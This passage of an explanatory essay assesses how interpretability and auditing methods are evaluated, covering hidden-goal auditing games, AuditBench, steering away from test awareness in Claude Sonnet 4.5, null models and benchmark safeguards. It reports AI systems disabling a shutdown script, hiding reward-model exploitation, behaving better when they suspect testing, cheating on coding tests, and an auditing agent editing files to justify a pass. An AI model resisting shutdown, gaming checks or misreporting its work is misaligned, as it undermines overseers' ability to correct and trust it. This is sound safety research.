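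The team chooses a downstream task by asking whether success at it would really make them more confident that they had made progress towards the goal. If it wouldn't, they need another task. Lower reconstruction error, the team's main measure of progress on SAEs in 2024, fails this test. Raising an average explanation score from 0.84 to 0.86 would probably fail it too.

Researchers should also try the simplest methods first, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning, and use complicated ones only when these fail. In one of the team's own experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems on a computer that was due to shut down before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after the researchers had asked it to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which of the two instructions took priority, rather than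 trying to protect itself. When the prompt stated that allowing the shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied, so the researchers didn't need to look at its activations. Another group later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt, so the explanation may not hold for every model.

Nanda thinks researchers can still follow their curiosity for a limited period, usually about two weeks, but should then find a task that shows whether they have learned something true and useful.

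### Four teams and a hidden goal

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known task of this kind in 2025. They trained a model to exploit errors in reward models and to hide that it did so, then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams that succeeded could inspect the model's activations and training data. Their methods included SAEs, searches through the data, and prompts designed to expose the hidden behavior. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the replies, and it failed.

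This is a good task for interpretability because the teams had to understand something about the model that they could not have guessed. But the successful teams had several advantages over the fourth, so nobody can tell how much the SAEs contributed. Nanda's team also points out that some of the solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search, because a small part of the training data openly discussed the flaw. A developer auditing its own model would have the training data too, but data that accidentally gave a model a hidden goal would rarely describe it so plainly.

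Games with human teams are hard to repeat because a team that knows the answer can't play again. Anthropic therefore built AI agents to investigate instead. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes one that uncovered 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had implanted in test models. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a copy of the hidden-goal model that outside researchers can use, described in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*.

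### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Nanda relies most on an example from a real audit, described in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*. The audit included a test with 100 invented situations that tempted the model to misbehave, for instance by giving it a chance to delete evidence against itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did nothing wrong in any of them, but in more than 80% it remarked that the situation looked like a test. It might have behaved well only because it thought someone was checking.

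The researchers collected 14 directions in the model's activity that seemed to represent testing or fiction. Ten were SAE features, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of prompts. For one of these, the researchers recorded the activations on a sentence saying that the assistant was undergoing a test, then on one saying that it was talking to a user, and subtracted:

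v = a(test) − a(conversation)

They then steered the model away from the idea of a test by changing its activations at every token to

a′ = a − c·v

where c sets the strength. With every direction they tried, the model mentioned tests much less. With some, it also began to misbehave, in up to 8 or 9% of the situations. Strong interference with a network might cause bad behaviour whatever the direction, so the researchers also tried ten random SAE features at the same strength as the others. These produced no misbehaviour at all.

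Most of the 14 directions gave misbehaviour rates between 0 and 5%, and the highest was about 8%. People often summarise this as a rise from 0% to 8%, which makes the effect sound larger and more certain than it was. If every direction had a true rate of 4% and they varied independently, the highest would still reach 8% about half the time. The effect also depended on the test. Misbehaviour rose from zero to one or a few cases in a set of 50 situations about sabotaging research, and stayed at zero in a set about financial crimes.

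Anthropic concludes that the model's good behaviour depended partly on its awareness of being tested. It also notes that even the highest rate was below the older Claude Sonnet 4's 11%. A gap of two or three cases in a hundred could easily be chance, but the difference is much clearer on research sabotage, where the older model misbehaved more than 40% of the time.

Success is also hard to define here, because nobody knows how the model would behave if it truly believed a situation was real. The researchers adjusted the steering strength to get the largest visible effects without badly degrading the model's answers. A direction that mixed the idea of testing with that of behaving ethically would also raise the misbehaviour rate. Anthropic can't rule this out, but considers it unlikely because the prompt pairs didn't mention good or bad behaviour. If researchers ranked steering directions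 by how much misbehaviour they produced, they would tend to select these mixed directions.

Nanda concludes that a very crude method, subtracting the activations on one pair of prompts, achieved more than years of ambitious reverse-engineering. This is a little unfair to SAEs. When Anthropic repeated the experiment in longer conversations run by an automated auditor, at least two directions increased several kinds of bad behaviour. One came from a pair of prompts, and the other was the SAE feature "Fake or suspicious content". The researchers had noticed that this feature became more active on misalignment tests during training. Its label suggested why that might matter, and in this case helped overseers decide what to test.

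The problem persists. In 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested, though the effects on its behaviour had so far been modest.

### Does a good tool make a good auditor?

A single audit can't show which tools work in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*. They trained each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests, into Llama 3.3 70B in four ways. Half of the models learned from conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, and the other half from documents that described it. Each model then had one of two kinds of further training not to confess.

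The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. At the end of each investigation it made ten predictions, and it succeeded if any of them captured the behaviour. This rule is generous, since a real auditor with one true lead and nine false ones would still have to find out which was true.

| Extra tool | Investigations that succeeded |
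|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with prompts from a second model | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with prompts from a second model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with prompts from a second model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the second model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Conversations recorded by another auditing program, Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the model's inputs and outputs, not its internals. In text completion, the model continues a piece of plain text outside the chat format; in user sampling, it writes the user's next message; and in prefilling, the auditor writes the beginning of the model's answer. These tools helped only when a second language model generated many varied prompts for them. SAEs helped little on any type of model.

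Sheshadri and colleagues developed the tools on 12 of the models, using a quick check of whether a tool's output contained information about the hidden behaviour. Their most important result, which they call the tool-to-agent gap, is that tools that did well on this check often failed to help the agent. For example, one model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the given tests. The SAE correctly showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent saw these features but asked only some general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating.

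The agent hardly used some tools. It never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the investigations where that tool was available. Other tools misled it. Steering models towards honesty made them confess to faults they didn't have, and the agent then spent its time on these confessions.

To succeed, an auditor needs a label that is both accurate and informative about the flaw, and must then notice it among everything else and think of the right question to ask. As the cheating model shows, an auditor can have informative labels and still fail at the later steps, which a better explanation score would not have fixed.

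There were exceptions, such as a model that was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts without extra tools and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, whose features about governance and regulation helped it decide what to ask. But with either of two tools in the table above, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16. Claude Haiku 4.5 is also a small model, and a better auditor might learn more from the same labels. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve.

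Another approach is to test a developer's whole audit instead of one tool at a time. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave a person and an auditing agent two harmless models and three trained to sabotage Anthropic. The auditors identified all three saboteurs and didn't flag either harmless model. But the saboteurs hadn't been trained to hide their intentions, so this mostly shows that the audit would catch a model that didn't try to avoid detection.

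### Planted flaws and natural ones

In all of these exercises except the Sonnet audit, researchers trained the flaw into the model on purpose. Critics doubt that such flaws resemble ones that arise by accident, and good evidence now supports their concern.

In AuditBench, averaged over tools, 51.3% of investigations succeeded on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. The groups had the same 14 behaviours and differed only in their training. On the hardest group, 9 of the 12 extra tools did worse than plain chat, and the best beat it by only 2.1 percentage points. A benchmark made only of the easiest group would have made the tools look much better.

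Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this more carefully in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They gave small models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, using seven training methods for each. They then adjusted the training until the models showed a quirk about equally often, so that a stronger quirk couldn't explain why some models were easier to read. The success of interpretability tools still varied enormously with the training method. Most researchers add a flaw to a finished model by briefly training it on little else. When Szablewski and colleagues instead mixed the quirk into the model's ordinary training, it was often harder to detect with the tools. It was harder still to detect when a second model learned the quirk by imitating the first. SAEs gave so little signal that Szablewski and colleagues left them out of the main results.

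They regard mixing the quirk into ordinary training as more realistic. This seems reasonable, but being harder to find doesn't by itself make a quirk more realistic, and nobody has a collection of naturally arising hidden goals to compare it with.

Planting a flaw can also damage the model. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 published models that each made yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. The models' conversation scores were 86% of the original model's, and a judge could often tell their written reasoning apart from the original's. The researchers retrained the models with a gentler method and tried nine interpretability tools before and after. The logit lens, which translates activations from partway through a model into likely next words, improved most on the models that had recovered most of their general knowledge and conversational ability.

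Damage to the model made this tool look worse than it would on an undamaged model, while the usual brief training seems to make tools in general look better than they should. We therefore can't discount all results on planted flaws by a fixed amount.

One reply is to plant flaws with more care. Wang and colleagues suggest blending the flawed model back towards the original by averaging their weights,

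W = (1 − q)·W₀ + q·W₁

where W₀ are the weights of the original, W₁ those of the flawed model, and q lies between 0 and 1. A lower q gives a more natural model with a weaker flaw, so the experimenter looks for a value at which the flaw is still clearly present. AuditBench's approach is to test every tool on models with several kinds of training, since nobody knows which kind future problems will resemble.

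The other reply is to look for odd behaviour that models already have instead of planting flaws. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and had an AI investigator pick out strange answers and edit the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a programming function, randomNum(max, min), in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigator renamed the parameters to a and b, the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30, so the original names had apparently misled it.

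In a prediction task built from these experiments, Claude Opus 4.8 read the conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. It then did the same with help from SAE features and their labels, a natural language autoencoder, or an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations). None of the three tools improved its predictions.

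Karvonen and colleagues think this is because a planted flaw appears out of place. If a model is hiding a secret word, a tool may show that word as active even though nothing in the conversation has mentioned it. The cause of natural behaviour is usually already in the prompt. A tool that reports the parameter names and the wrong range gives the auditor no new information, because it doesn't show how they are connected. A judge found the cause explicitly stated in the natural language autoencoder's texts for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

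They also re-examined four published cases in which that method had seemed to explain a real behaviour, including the Claude model that answered English prompts in Russian. Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. Guesses are easy to produce, though, and the tool may still have helped Anthropic's team decide which one to check first.

This is the most worrying result for interpretability tools so far, but it covers only part of what overseers need. The task excluded steering, and so would have excluded the method used on Sonnet 4.5, because changing the model is too close to running the experiment itself. It also leaves out problems with no clear cause in the prompt. A hidden goal might well be more like a planted flaw than like confusion over parameter names because, like the flaw, it would be active even when nothing in the conversation mentions it.

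### Overfitting the task

Goodhart's law still applies when a task replaces a score. Nanda's team acknowledges this with the example of a lie detector that only works when a model writes something like "I should lie now". The detector could do perfectly on a test full of such admissions and still miss a model that deceives people without announcing it. SCR and TPP are also reasons for caution, since both involve using an SAE's features and both proved unreliable.

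The team sensibly advises researchers to keep looking for ways that success on the task could diverge from the goal, and to replace the task when it does. But the advice doesn't explain how to notice the divergence, and a researcher who could easily notice it would have little need for the task.

In practice, tasks are somewhat harder to over-optimize than explanation scores. Running a steering test takes far longer than computing an explanation score, and a game with four human teams takes longer still, so nobody can repeat these thousands of times and keep the best result. AI auditors weaken this protection. AuditBench already involved more than 11,000 investigations, and someone could use the same agent to choose between tools or even to train them.

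A task can also be hard to exploit because it is difficult. Karvonen and colleagues let Claude Fable 5 adjust the prompts and settings for each of their tools overnight to improve the predictions, and it still produced no benefit. A night isn't very long, but a determined search on the leaky fuzzing data Chen studied would probably have found the trick of counting marks much sooner.

### Success without understanding

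Another objection is that judging explanations by tasks rewards whatever works, whether or not anyone learns how the model functions. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, by yogesh, distinguishes two measures of progress, one for understanding and one for results. Nanda's proposal is supposed to keep both, but yogesh expects results to take over because they are much easier to assess. Interpretability methods also have to compete with methods that never look inside the model and take fewer resources to use. Only those that beat the simpler methods will survive, so a method that taught us a lot about the model could be dropped.

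A research manager who looked only at success rates in the AuditBench results would fund text completion and drop SAEs. But text completion works by getting a model to repeat what it learned in training, and it reveals nothing about why the model behaves as it does. It was also much less helpful on models that had learned their flaw from demonstrations.

Nanda's team replies that a task can measure understanding, as the hidden-goal game did, and that any surprising prediction about a model can serve as a task if someone then checks it. Karvonen and colleagues' prediction task also measures understanding, because a method can do well only by helping someone anticipate what the model will do. This answers the claim that tasks must ignore understanding, but not the worry about incentives, since researchers may still prefer tasks that are easier to do well on.

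yogesh also thinks natural language autoencoders will end up failing on both scoreboards. Nobody can trace which part of the activations led to a given sentence, and the sentence may describe a thought the model never had. The first complaint is correct, but the second seems too strong as a prediction of failure. Overseers use plenty of evidence that is sometimes wrong, and they can check it by other means, as Anthropic did when it went looking for the faulty training data.

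### Room for basic science

Some researchers object to asking what a project is for. Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how mechanics or evolution would change the world, and a rule of dropping ideas after two weeks without a useful result might have stopped them both. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* lists discoveries about networks that later led to practical improvements. One example is induction heads, components that help a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Their discovery led to better designs for another type of language model.

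Nanda's team accepts that free exploration might produce the most important results and wants part of the field to continue with it. But it suspects that researchers already explore more than the value of the work justifies, because they enjoy it, and that most people would do better to move towards tasks. The list of past successes can't settle this, because it leaves out the discoveries that never proved useful and so doesn't show how often basic research succeeds.

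Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which ran the steering experiments on Sonnet 4.5, takes an approach between these positions. Its researchers pick an interesting question and try whatever they like until they understand what is going on. Lindsey finds tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful along the way, and is wary of focusing on them too much. So the best-known success of task-based interpretability came from a team that doesn't let tasks guide most of its work. Nanda's team thinks this approach works for Lindsey's researchers because they have unusually good judgement and choose questions that few others have studied, and doubts that most researchers could copy it.

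The most ambitious view is that researchers should still aim for what *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* calls "a full bottom-up understanding of neural networks". Leo Gao, who led the work on the GPT-4 SAE, makes the strongest case for this in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a reply to Nanda's team from December 2025. Gao compares understanding a network to fixing a computer program. A programmer can add commands that print values, but each printout gives only a little information, and together they may mislead. A debugger lets the programmer inspect the program as it runs, which often reveals several wrong assumptions at once. Gao expects understanding to help most with questions that behaviour can't settle, such as whether a model is only pretending to share its developers' aims.

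Gao also argues that advanced AI will probably differ a lot from current models, and that a fix that works for reasons nobody understands could stop working without warning. This is a serious problem for every task in this section, because they all use existing models. A team could do well on AuditBench for years without knowing whether its methods would work on the next type of system.

Gao also wants to keep measuring explanations. One of the proposed tests resembles OpenAI's ablation scoring, which replaces the real activations with predictions from a label. Gao says every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests of this kind, so researchers have to work with weaker ones. They have made progress on the weaker tests. A 2022 explanation of one simple behaviour involved more than two dozen components called attention heads, or over 1,500 separate channels. Gao's team can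 now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons, though only in models it trained from scratch to be easy to interpret.

One critic replied to Gao that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, so any answer about the model would leave out details that could make it wrong. The critic argued that if Gao would accept a good approximation, it was unclear how Gao's approach differed from Nanda's. A supporter answered that task-based methods can ultimately achieve less, because a model trained or selected against a warning signal may learn to hide it, and a deeper understanding would give people better ways to respond.

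Gao's programme would also face Goodhart's law. The plan is to design good measures of interpretability and then improve scores on them, perhaps until someone fully understands a model the size of GPT-1. Gao expects researchers to find flaws in these measures along the way and to need new ones.

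## Which safeguards keep a score useful?

Explanation scores would be much safer to use if researchers could tell when one was misleading. Several proposals, most of them from 2026, try to make this possible, but each covers only some of the ways a score can fail.

| Safeguard | What it can detect | Extra cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free rules and shuffled labels | Test items that give away the answer | Almost nothing for the rules, a second round of scoring for the labels | Cues nobody thought to try |
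| Null models | High scores for a network that has learned nothing | A new SAE for every random network | Unhelpful labels in a trained network |
| Synthetic data | SAEs that miss features known to exist | Training extra SAEs | Anything about labels |
| Stability check | Scores that depend on which texts the program drew | A few more rounds of scoring | Errors that are the same every time |
| Minimum reliable difference | Gaps that could be noise | About five runs | Luck in training, biased scores |
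| Rerunning the code | Claims that the experiments don't support | Up to about an hour of an agent's time | A bad measure, correctly applied |
| Hidden tasks and blinded auditors | Tuning to a known test, labels that don't help | Hundreds of attempts and new flawed models | Problems unlike the planted ones |

### Rules that never read the label

Chen wants researchers to print every score next to the best score that a rule could get without reading the label. The rules may use only the way a program built the test items, for example how many tokens it marked, and researchers have to choose the rules in advance. Call the scorer f, the real label e, another feature's label ẽ, and the score of the best rule on the same items S. A score then counts as evidence about the label only if

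score(f, e) > S and score(f, ẽ) ≤ S

The scorer must beat every rule when given the real label and lose that advantage when given the wrong one.

Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing scores fail because counting the marks scored higher than the language models did. The models probably did read the labels, but nobody could tell that from the scores alone.

The condition on shuffled labels needs a margin of error. On clean test items, the best rule scores close to chance, so a little noise can push the score with shuffled labels above the rule's score. On Chen's clean windows, the best fixed position scored 0.015. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.019 with shuffled labels, so it technically fails the condition, even though it scored far higher with real labels.

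Removing the leaks is better, but difficult. EleutherAI's current scoring code no longer centres its windows by default, so guessing the middle token doesn't work. But the code always marks the same position in inactive texts, and a rule based only on that position gets a balanced accuracy of 0.978. Centring the windows again stops this rule from working, but Chen then found another that scored 0.994.

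For marks, there is a limit that doesn't depend on anyone guessing the right rule:

BA ≤ ½ (1 + TV)

The total variation distance (TV) measures how differently the program marks active and inactive texts, from 0 (no difference) to 1 (no overlap). If TV is 0.2, no rule that uses only the marks can score above 0.6. A benchmark maintainer can reduce TV to zero by copying the patterns of marks from active texts onto inactive ones.

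Simulation needs a further check, because a test that mixes active and random texts gives credit for telling the two apart. Chen splits the correlation into two parts:

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

Here r_w is the correlation within texts, after subtracting each text's mean, and r_b is the correlation between the texts' means. η² is the share of the true activity's variance that lies between texts, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. On 400 of OpenAI's neurons, the commercial model Jev averaged 0.197 and GPT-4 averaged 0.160, but 0.027 of that 0.037 lead came from the between-text part, so Jev was mainly better at telling which texts were active and only slightly better at finding the right words in them.

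### Null models

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis involved many statistical tests with no correction for their number, so parts of the salmon's brain seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has similar problems, and that researchers should test every finding against a null model.

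For a baseline, researchers can use a fully random network, randomise only one block of layers, rotate the activations at random, or use a checkpoint from partway through training. Several of these options need at most one pass through the network. Twenty random versions are enough for a test at the usual 5% level, since a result that beats all 20 has a p-value of 1/21, or about 0.048.

SAEs take more compute to check against random networks, because each network needs its own SAE. *PhysSAE* (2026) did this for small networks that solve equations from physics. It compared each trained network with at least 20 others, five of them untrained and the rest trained on different equations. A result counted only if it exceeded the 95th percentile of the comparison group. Training 20 extra SAEs would take a lot of compute for a large language model, but even one or two would have revealed the overlap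 that Heap and colleagues found between trained and random networks.

The null model also has to be hard enough to beat. *PhysSAE* tried shuffling each concept's values across the points where the network was measured, and every concept passed easily. Shuffling destroys smoothness, and even a random network computes smooth functions, so passing this test was no evidence that training had produced the concept. Shuffling labels between features has a similar weakness. An accurate label for a random network's "papers" feature would pass, because it predicts that feature better than another feature's label does.

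*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* admits that beating a null model is a weak test. Several incompatible explanations may fit the same activity equally well, and comparing each one to a null model can't distinguish between them.

### Synthetic data

Artificial activity avoids part of this problem because researchers know which features it contains. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses more realistic artificial activity than earlier versions. About two thirds of its 16,384 features form trees, in which a feature can be active only when its parent is. For example, a "poodle" feature would need "dog" to be active. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that one design, the Matching Pursuit SAE, reconstructed the activity better by exploiting noise from overlapping features, without learning the true ones. On a real language model, this would have looked like progress because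 researchers couldn't have compared the learned features with the true ones.

Results on synthetic data depend on how researchers build it. When Chanin changed details such as how often features were active, the rank correlation between SCR and true quality ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. In the simpler simulation by Korznikov and colleagues, the TopK SAE design recovered nearly all of the true features in one version of the data but not in the other. Synthetic data can therefore expose a bad design, but success on it is weaker evidence that a design is good. Synthetic data also can't test labels.

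### Repeating the measurement

The stability check from van der Ben and colleagues is simple. Researchers score the same features several times and change one thing, by default the random draw of example texts. They then compute the ICC, which should be at least 0.5, and compare the lists of top features. For two lists A and B of k features each, chosen from N, the overlap is

J = (features in both lists) / (features in either list)

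Two random lists have an overlap of about k / (2N − k). The lists pass if their overlap is at least twice that.

This test is very easy to pass. With ten features out of 250, the chance level is 10/490, or 0.020. Two lists that share only one feature have an overlap of 1/19, or 0.053, which is 2.6 times chance, so they pass even though nine of the ten features differ. Someone who plans to set alarms on the top ten features should require much more overlap.

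The check, with five draws for 250 features, would cost less than $10 at the 2024 prices that Paulo and colleagues estimated for detection.

Van der Ben and colleagues also propose a checklist in which researchers report the collection of texts, how they chose the examples, the number of draws, the explainer, and at least one measure of stability. The checklist leaves out the scorer, which their experiments never varied, and how the program builds the inactive examples, where Chen found the worst leaks. The stability check wouldn't detect those leaks either, because a cue that is present in every run makes the scores more stable, if anything.

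Researchers should also be careful about discarding whatever is unstable. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studied a model that predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules. It measured a different kind of stability, whether a feature reappears in a retrained SAE. Five features that matched known biology, four of them for places where a protein binds zinc, scored between 0.21 and 0.41, so a cutoff of 0.5 would have removed them all. Such a cutoff could also remove the one feature relevant to an audit.

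For comparing whole SAEs, Chanin calculates the smallest gap worth believing. If one score has a standard deviation of s between runs, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of s√2. Chanin estimated s from only five runs, so the usual multiplier of 1.96 rises to 2.78:

minimum reliable difference = 2.78 × s√2 ≈ 3.93 s

For the explanation score, s was 0.004 and the threshold is 0.016. The threshold is 0.031 for SCR with ten features removed and 0.083 for TPP with 50 removed, which is nearly as large as the TPP score itself (0.094). These thresholds are only a rough guide for other SAEs, because the noise varied by up to a factor of two among the four that Chanin tested. The noise in the explanation score also depends on how many features are scored. Chanin scored 1,000, and a group that scores only 100 should expect about three times the noise and a threshold near 0.05.

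### Rerunning the research

Some errors come from how researchers ran or described an experiment rather than from the score. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) introduces MechEvalAgent, an agent that looks for these errors. It reads a project's report, runs the code, tries to reproduce the results, and tests whether the findings hold for a new model or new data. It answers a list of yes-or-no questions three times, and a project passes a question only if it passes all three times.

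They tried it on 30 interpretability projects, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people. More than 90% had at least one reproducibility problem, often code that didn't run. One AI agent had written that its evidence "strongly supports" a hypothesis, even though the circuit it had found retained −4.2% of the model's performance. Another had calculated a correlation on the first 20 examples without saying so.

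Human experts found 87 problems in these projects. MechEvalAgent found 67 of them and 51 others. Its agreement with the experts was above 80%, but fell to about 45% when it couldn't run the code. The experts averaged 2.2 hours per project, while the agent usually took less than 30 minutes for the AI-written projects and about an hour for the others.

The 51 extra problems may include some false alarms, because one bad run out of three is enough to fail a project. The three experts rated the agent's assessments above 4.7 out of 5, but they also co-wrote the paper, and only one of them checked each project. More worryingly, in early runs the agent sometimes edited the files it was checking so that it could justify a pass. Bai and colleagues dealt with this by restricting its access and monitoring changes to the files.

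An agent like this would help most with research by other agents, because they produce more than people can check. But it can't tell whether the measure was worth computing. If it reran Neuronpedia's fuzzing tests, it would get the same scores and probably approve them.

### Hidden tasks and blinded auditors

Researchers can't tune a method to test items they haven't seen. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that find circuits and features, therefore keeps one test set private. Researchers can try their methods on a public test set as often as they like, then upload the results for scoring on the private one. For sentences like the one about Mary and John, the private set contains names and objects that don't occur in the public data. Two of the four tasks were already popular, and Mueller and colleagues chose the other two because hardly anyone had studied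 them. They warn that researchers who keep working on the same tasks may make progress only on those tasks.

Testing on new names shows whether a method has memorised the old ones, but a method that works only on that kind of sentence would still score well. The private test set also becomes less private over time, because every submission returns a score and a team that submits a hundred times can learn about the set from the results.

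When testing labels, it is best to hide the flaw that an auditor has to find. Sheshadri and colleagues released the AuditBench models and their auditing agent, so other groups can repeat the experiments. But anyone can now tune a tool to the models' 14 behaviours, and future language models may be trained on text that describes them. A fair test of new labels would therefore need unpublished flaws.

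The auditors and whoever grades their answers should also not know whether the labels are old or new. Giving a third group shuffled labels would help, because a test of usefulness without a null model can produce spurious findings too. Even shuffled labels might help an auditor by suggesting questions to ask, much as the most successful AuditBench tools helped by generating many varied prompts. If auditors do as well with shuffled labels as with real ones, the content of the labels isn't helping.

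### A new SAE scores 0.85 instead of 0.84

Suppose a team scores 1,000 features from an established SAE and 1,000 from its new design, once each, and gets 0.84 and 0.85. The gap is below the 0.016 that Chanin calculated for single runs. If the two SAEs were equally good and the noise were the same as in Chanin's test, a gap of at least 0.01 would appear about 15% of the time, so the team can't tell whether the higher score reflects a better design or noise.

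It also helps to know how well a trivial baseline scores. Ten of the 14 windows in SAEBench's usual test are random, so a rule that always answers "inactive" would be right about 71% of the time. In a smaller version of the test, Chanin found that an SAE with random weights scored 0.694 and a normal one 0.790. The team's gain is therefore about a tenth of the difference between those two scores.

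Before saying that the new labels help an auditor, the team should:

1. Score each SAE five times with different random seeds. By Chanin's formula this lowers the threshold to about 0.006. (Chanin prints an even lower figure, which doesn't follow from the formula.)
2. Train both designs at least three times, since the new one may have had a lucky start, and say how many other designs it tried.
3. Check that both SAEs are equally sparse, and report the best label-free rule and the shuffled labels for each.
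4. Repeat the comparison with another explainer, another scorer and other texts.
5. Find out which features improved. A gain on features for single words is little use to an auditor, and labels for rare features should also hold on unusual texts, such as translations.
6. Give the old, new and shuffled labels to blinded auditors, along with a group that has no labels and one that has a simpler tool.

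The first two steps would be enough to say that the new design gets higher explanation scores on this test. The claim about auditors depends on the last step, which takes by far the most resources. Detecting a rise in the success rate from 50% to 55% takes almost 1,600 attempts per group, and a 0.01 gain in the score may well have a smaller effect. It would usually make more sense to wait for a bigger improvement before running an audit.

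### Should the measure stay the same?

If every group used the same texts, explainer, scorer and prompts, their scores would be much easier to compare. But every group would also select for the same quirks. A leak like the one in Neuronpedia's data would affect all published scores, and the methods that happened to benefit from it would rank higher.

Changing a metric removes its old quirks but makes new scores hard to compare with earlier ones. SAEBench has done this once, when it added the probing test with 113 datasets. The SAE in Chanin's main noise test scored 0.852 on the older probing test and 0.800 on the newer one, both with five features. A reader who compared scores from before and after the change might think that SAEs had got worse.

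Maintainers can get most of both advantages by scoring a set of old SAEs on each new version of the benchmark. Wang and colleagues needed about ten minutes of computing for an explanation score, so 200 SAEs would take around 33 hours. Maintainers could also keep one part of the test fixed and replace a hidden part every year. If a method keeps improving on the fixed part but not on new hidden parts, people have probably started to overfit to the fixed part.

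Individual teams can do something similar by choosing labels with one scorer and reporting the score from another. This protects against errors specific to one scorer, but not against errors that both share.

A second indicator is most useful if the easiest way to raise the first doesn't also raise the second. In research policy, Italy used several indicators, as the Leiden Manifesto later recommended, but self-citations still rose, and a self-citation could raise two of the three. Detection, fuzzing and simulation are similarly related, since all three reward predicting when a feature is active. SAEBench's probing tests also measure only activity. When Chanin shuffled an SAE's directions, only the scores for SCR, TPP and the editing test dropped sharply.

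Having many measures also lets researchers pick the one that makes their method look best. Chanin found that SAEBench's measures ranked similar SAEs almost independently, with an average rank correlation of 0.08. If six measures were fully independent, an SAE no better than three rivals would come first on at least one 82% of the time. Researchers should therefore say before the experiment which measure they will judge the results by.

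Pass marks also require caution, because Italian professors responded to thresholds. A researcher could easily reach an ICC of 0.5 dishonestly by adding some features with hopeless labels to the sample. This increases the differences between features and raises the ICC without making any single score more precise.

The manifesto also says that people should be able to check the data used to judge them, which conflicts with hidden tests. Publishing each hidden set once a new one replaces it would be a reasonable compromise. Chen needed stored examples and public code to find the leaks, and in a permanently secret benchmark they could have gone unnoticed for years.

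### Who could apply the safeguards

Authors can do the easier checks themselves, and reviewers can ask for them. A reviewer can ask how many times the authors scored each SAE, how many times they trained it, and what a label-free rule would have scored, all without rerunning anything. Conferences could run something like MechEvalAgent on submissions and pass its findings to the reviewers, who would still have to judge whether the measure suits the claim.

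Benchmark maintainers probably have the most influence, because a fix to shared code reaches everyone who uses it. They could match the marks on active and inactive texts, store the exact test items, and print the label-free score automatically. Authors who benefit from a leak have little reason to make these changes on their own.

Researchers have adopted only some of these safeguards so far. SAEBench has its larger probing test, and *PhysSAE* used null networks. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a community competition that adopted MIB, so private test sets already have some users. Other groups don't seem to have adopted the stability check or the checklist yet, but both date from the summer of 2026. Chen's proposal appeared on 1 December 2026, so nobody has had time to adopt it.

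Hidden auditing tasks are the hardest safeguard to sustain. Somebody has to keep training flawed models, keep the flaws secret, and replace the models once the flaws become known, and little of this work leads to publications. Funders could pay an independent group to do it. Laboratories could contribute unpublished problems that they found in their own models during training, which would also make the tests less dependent on planted flaws. Anthropic has already run a blinded exercise with four teams, but its researchers planted the flaw.
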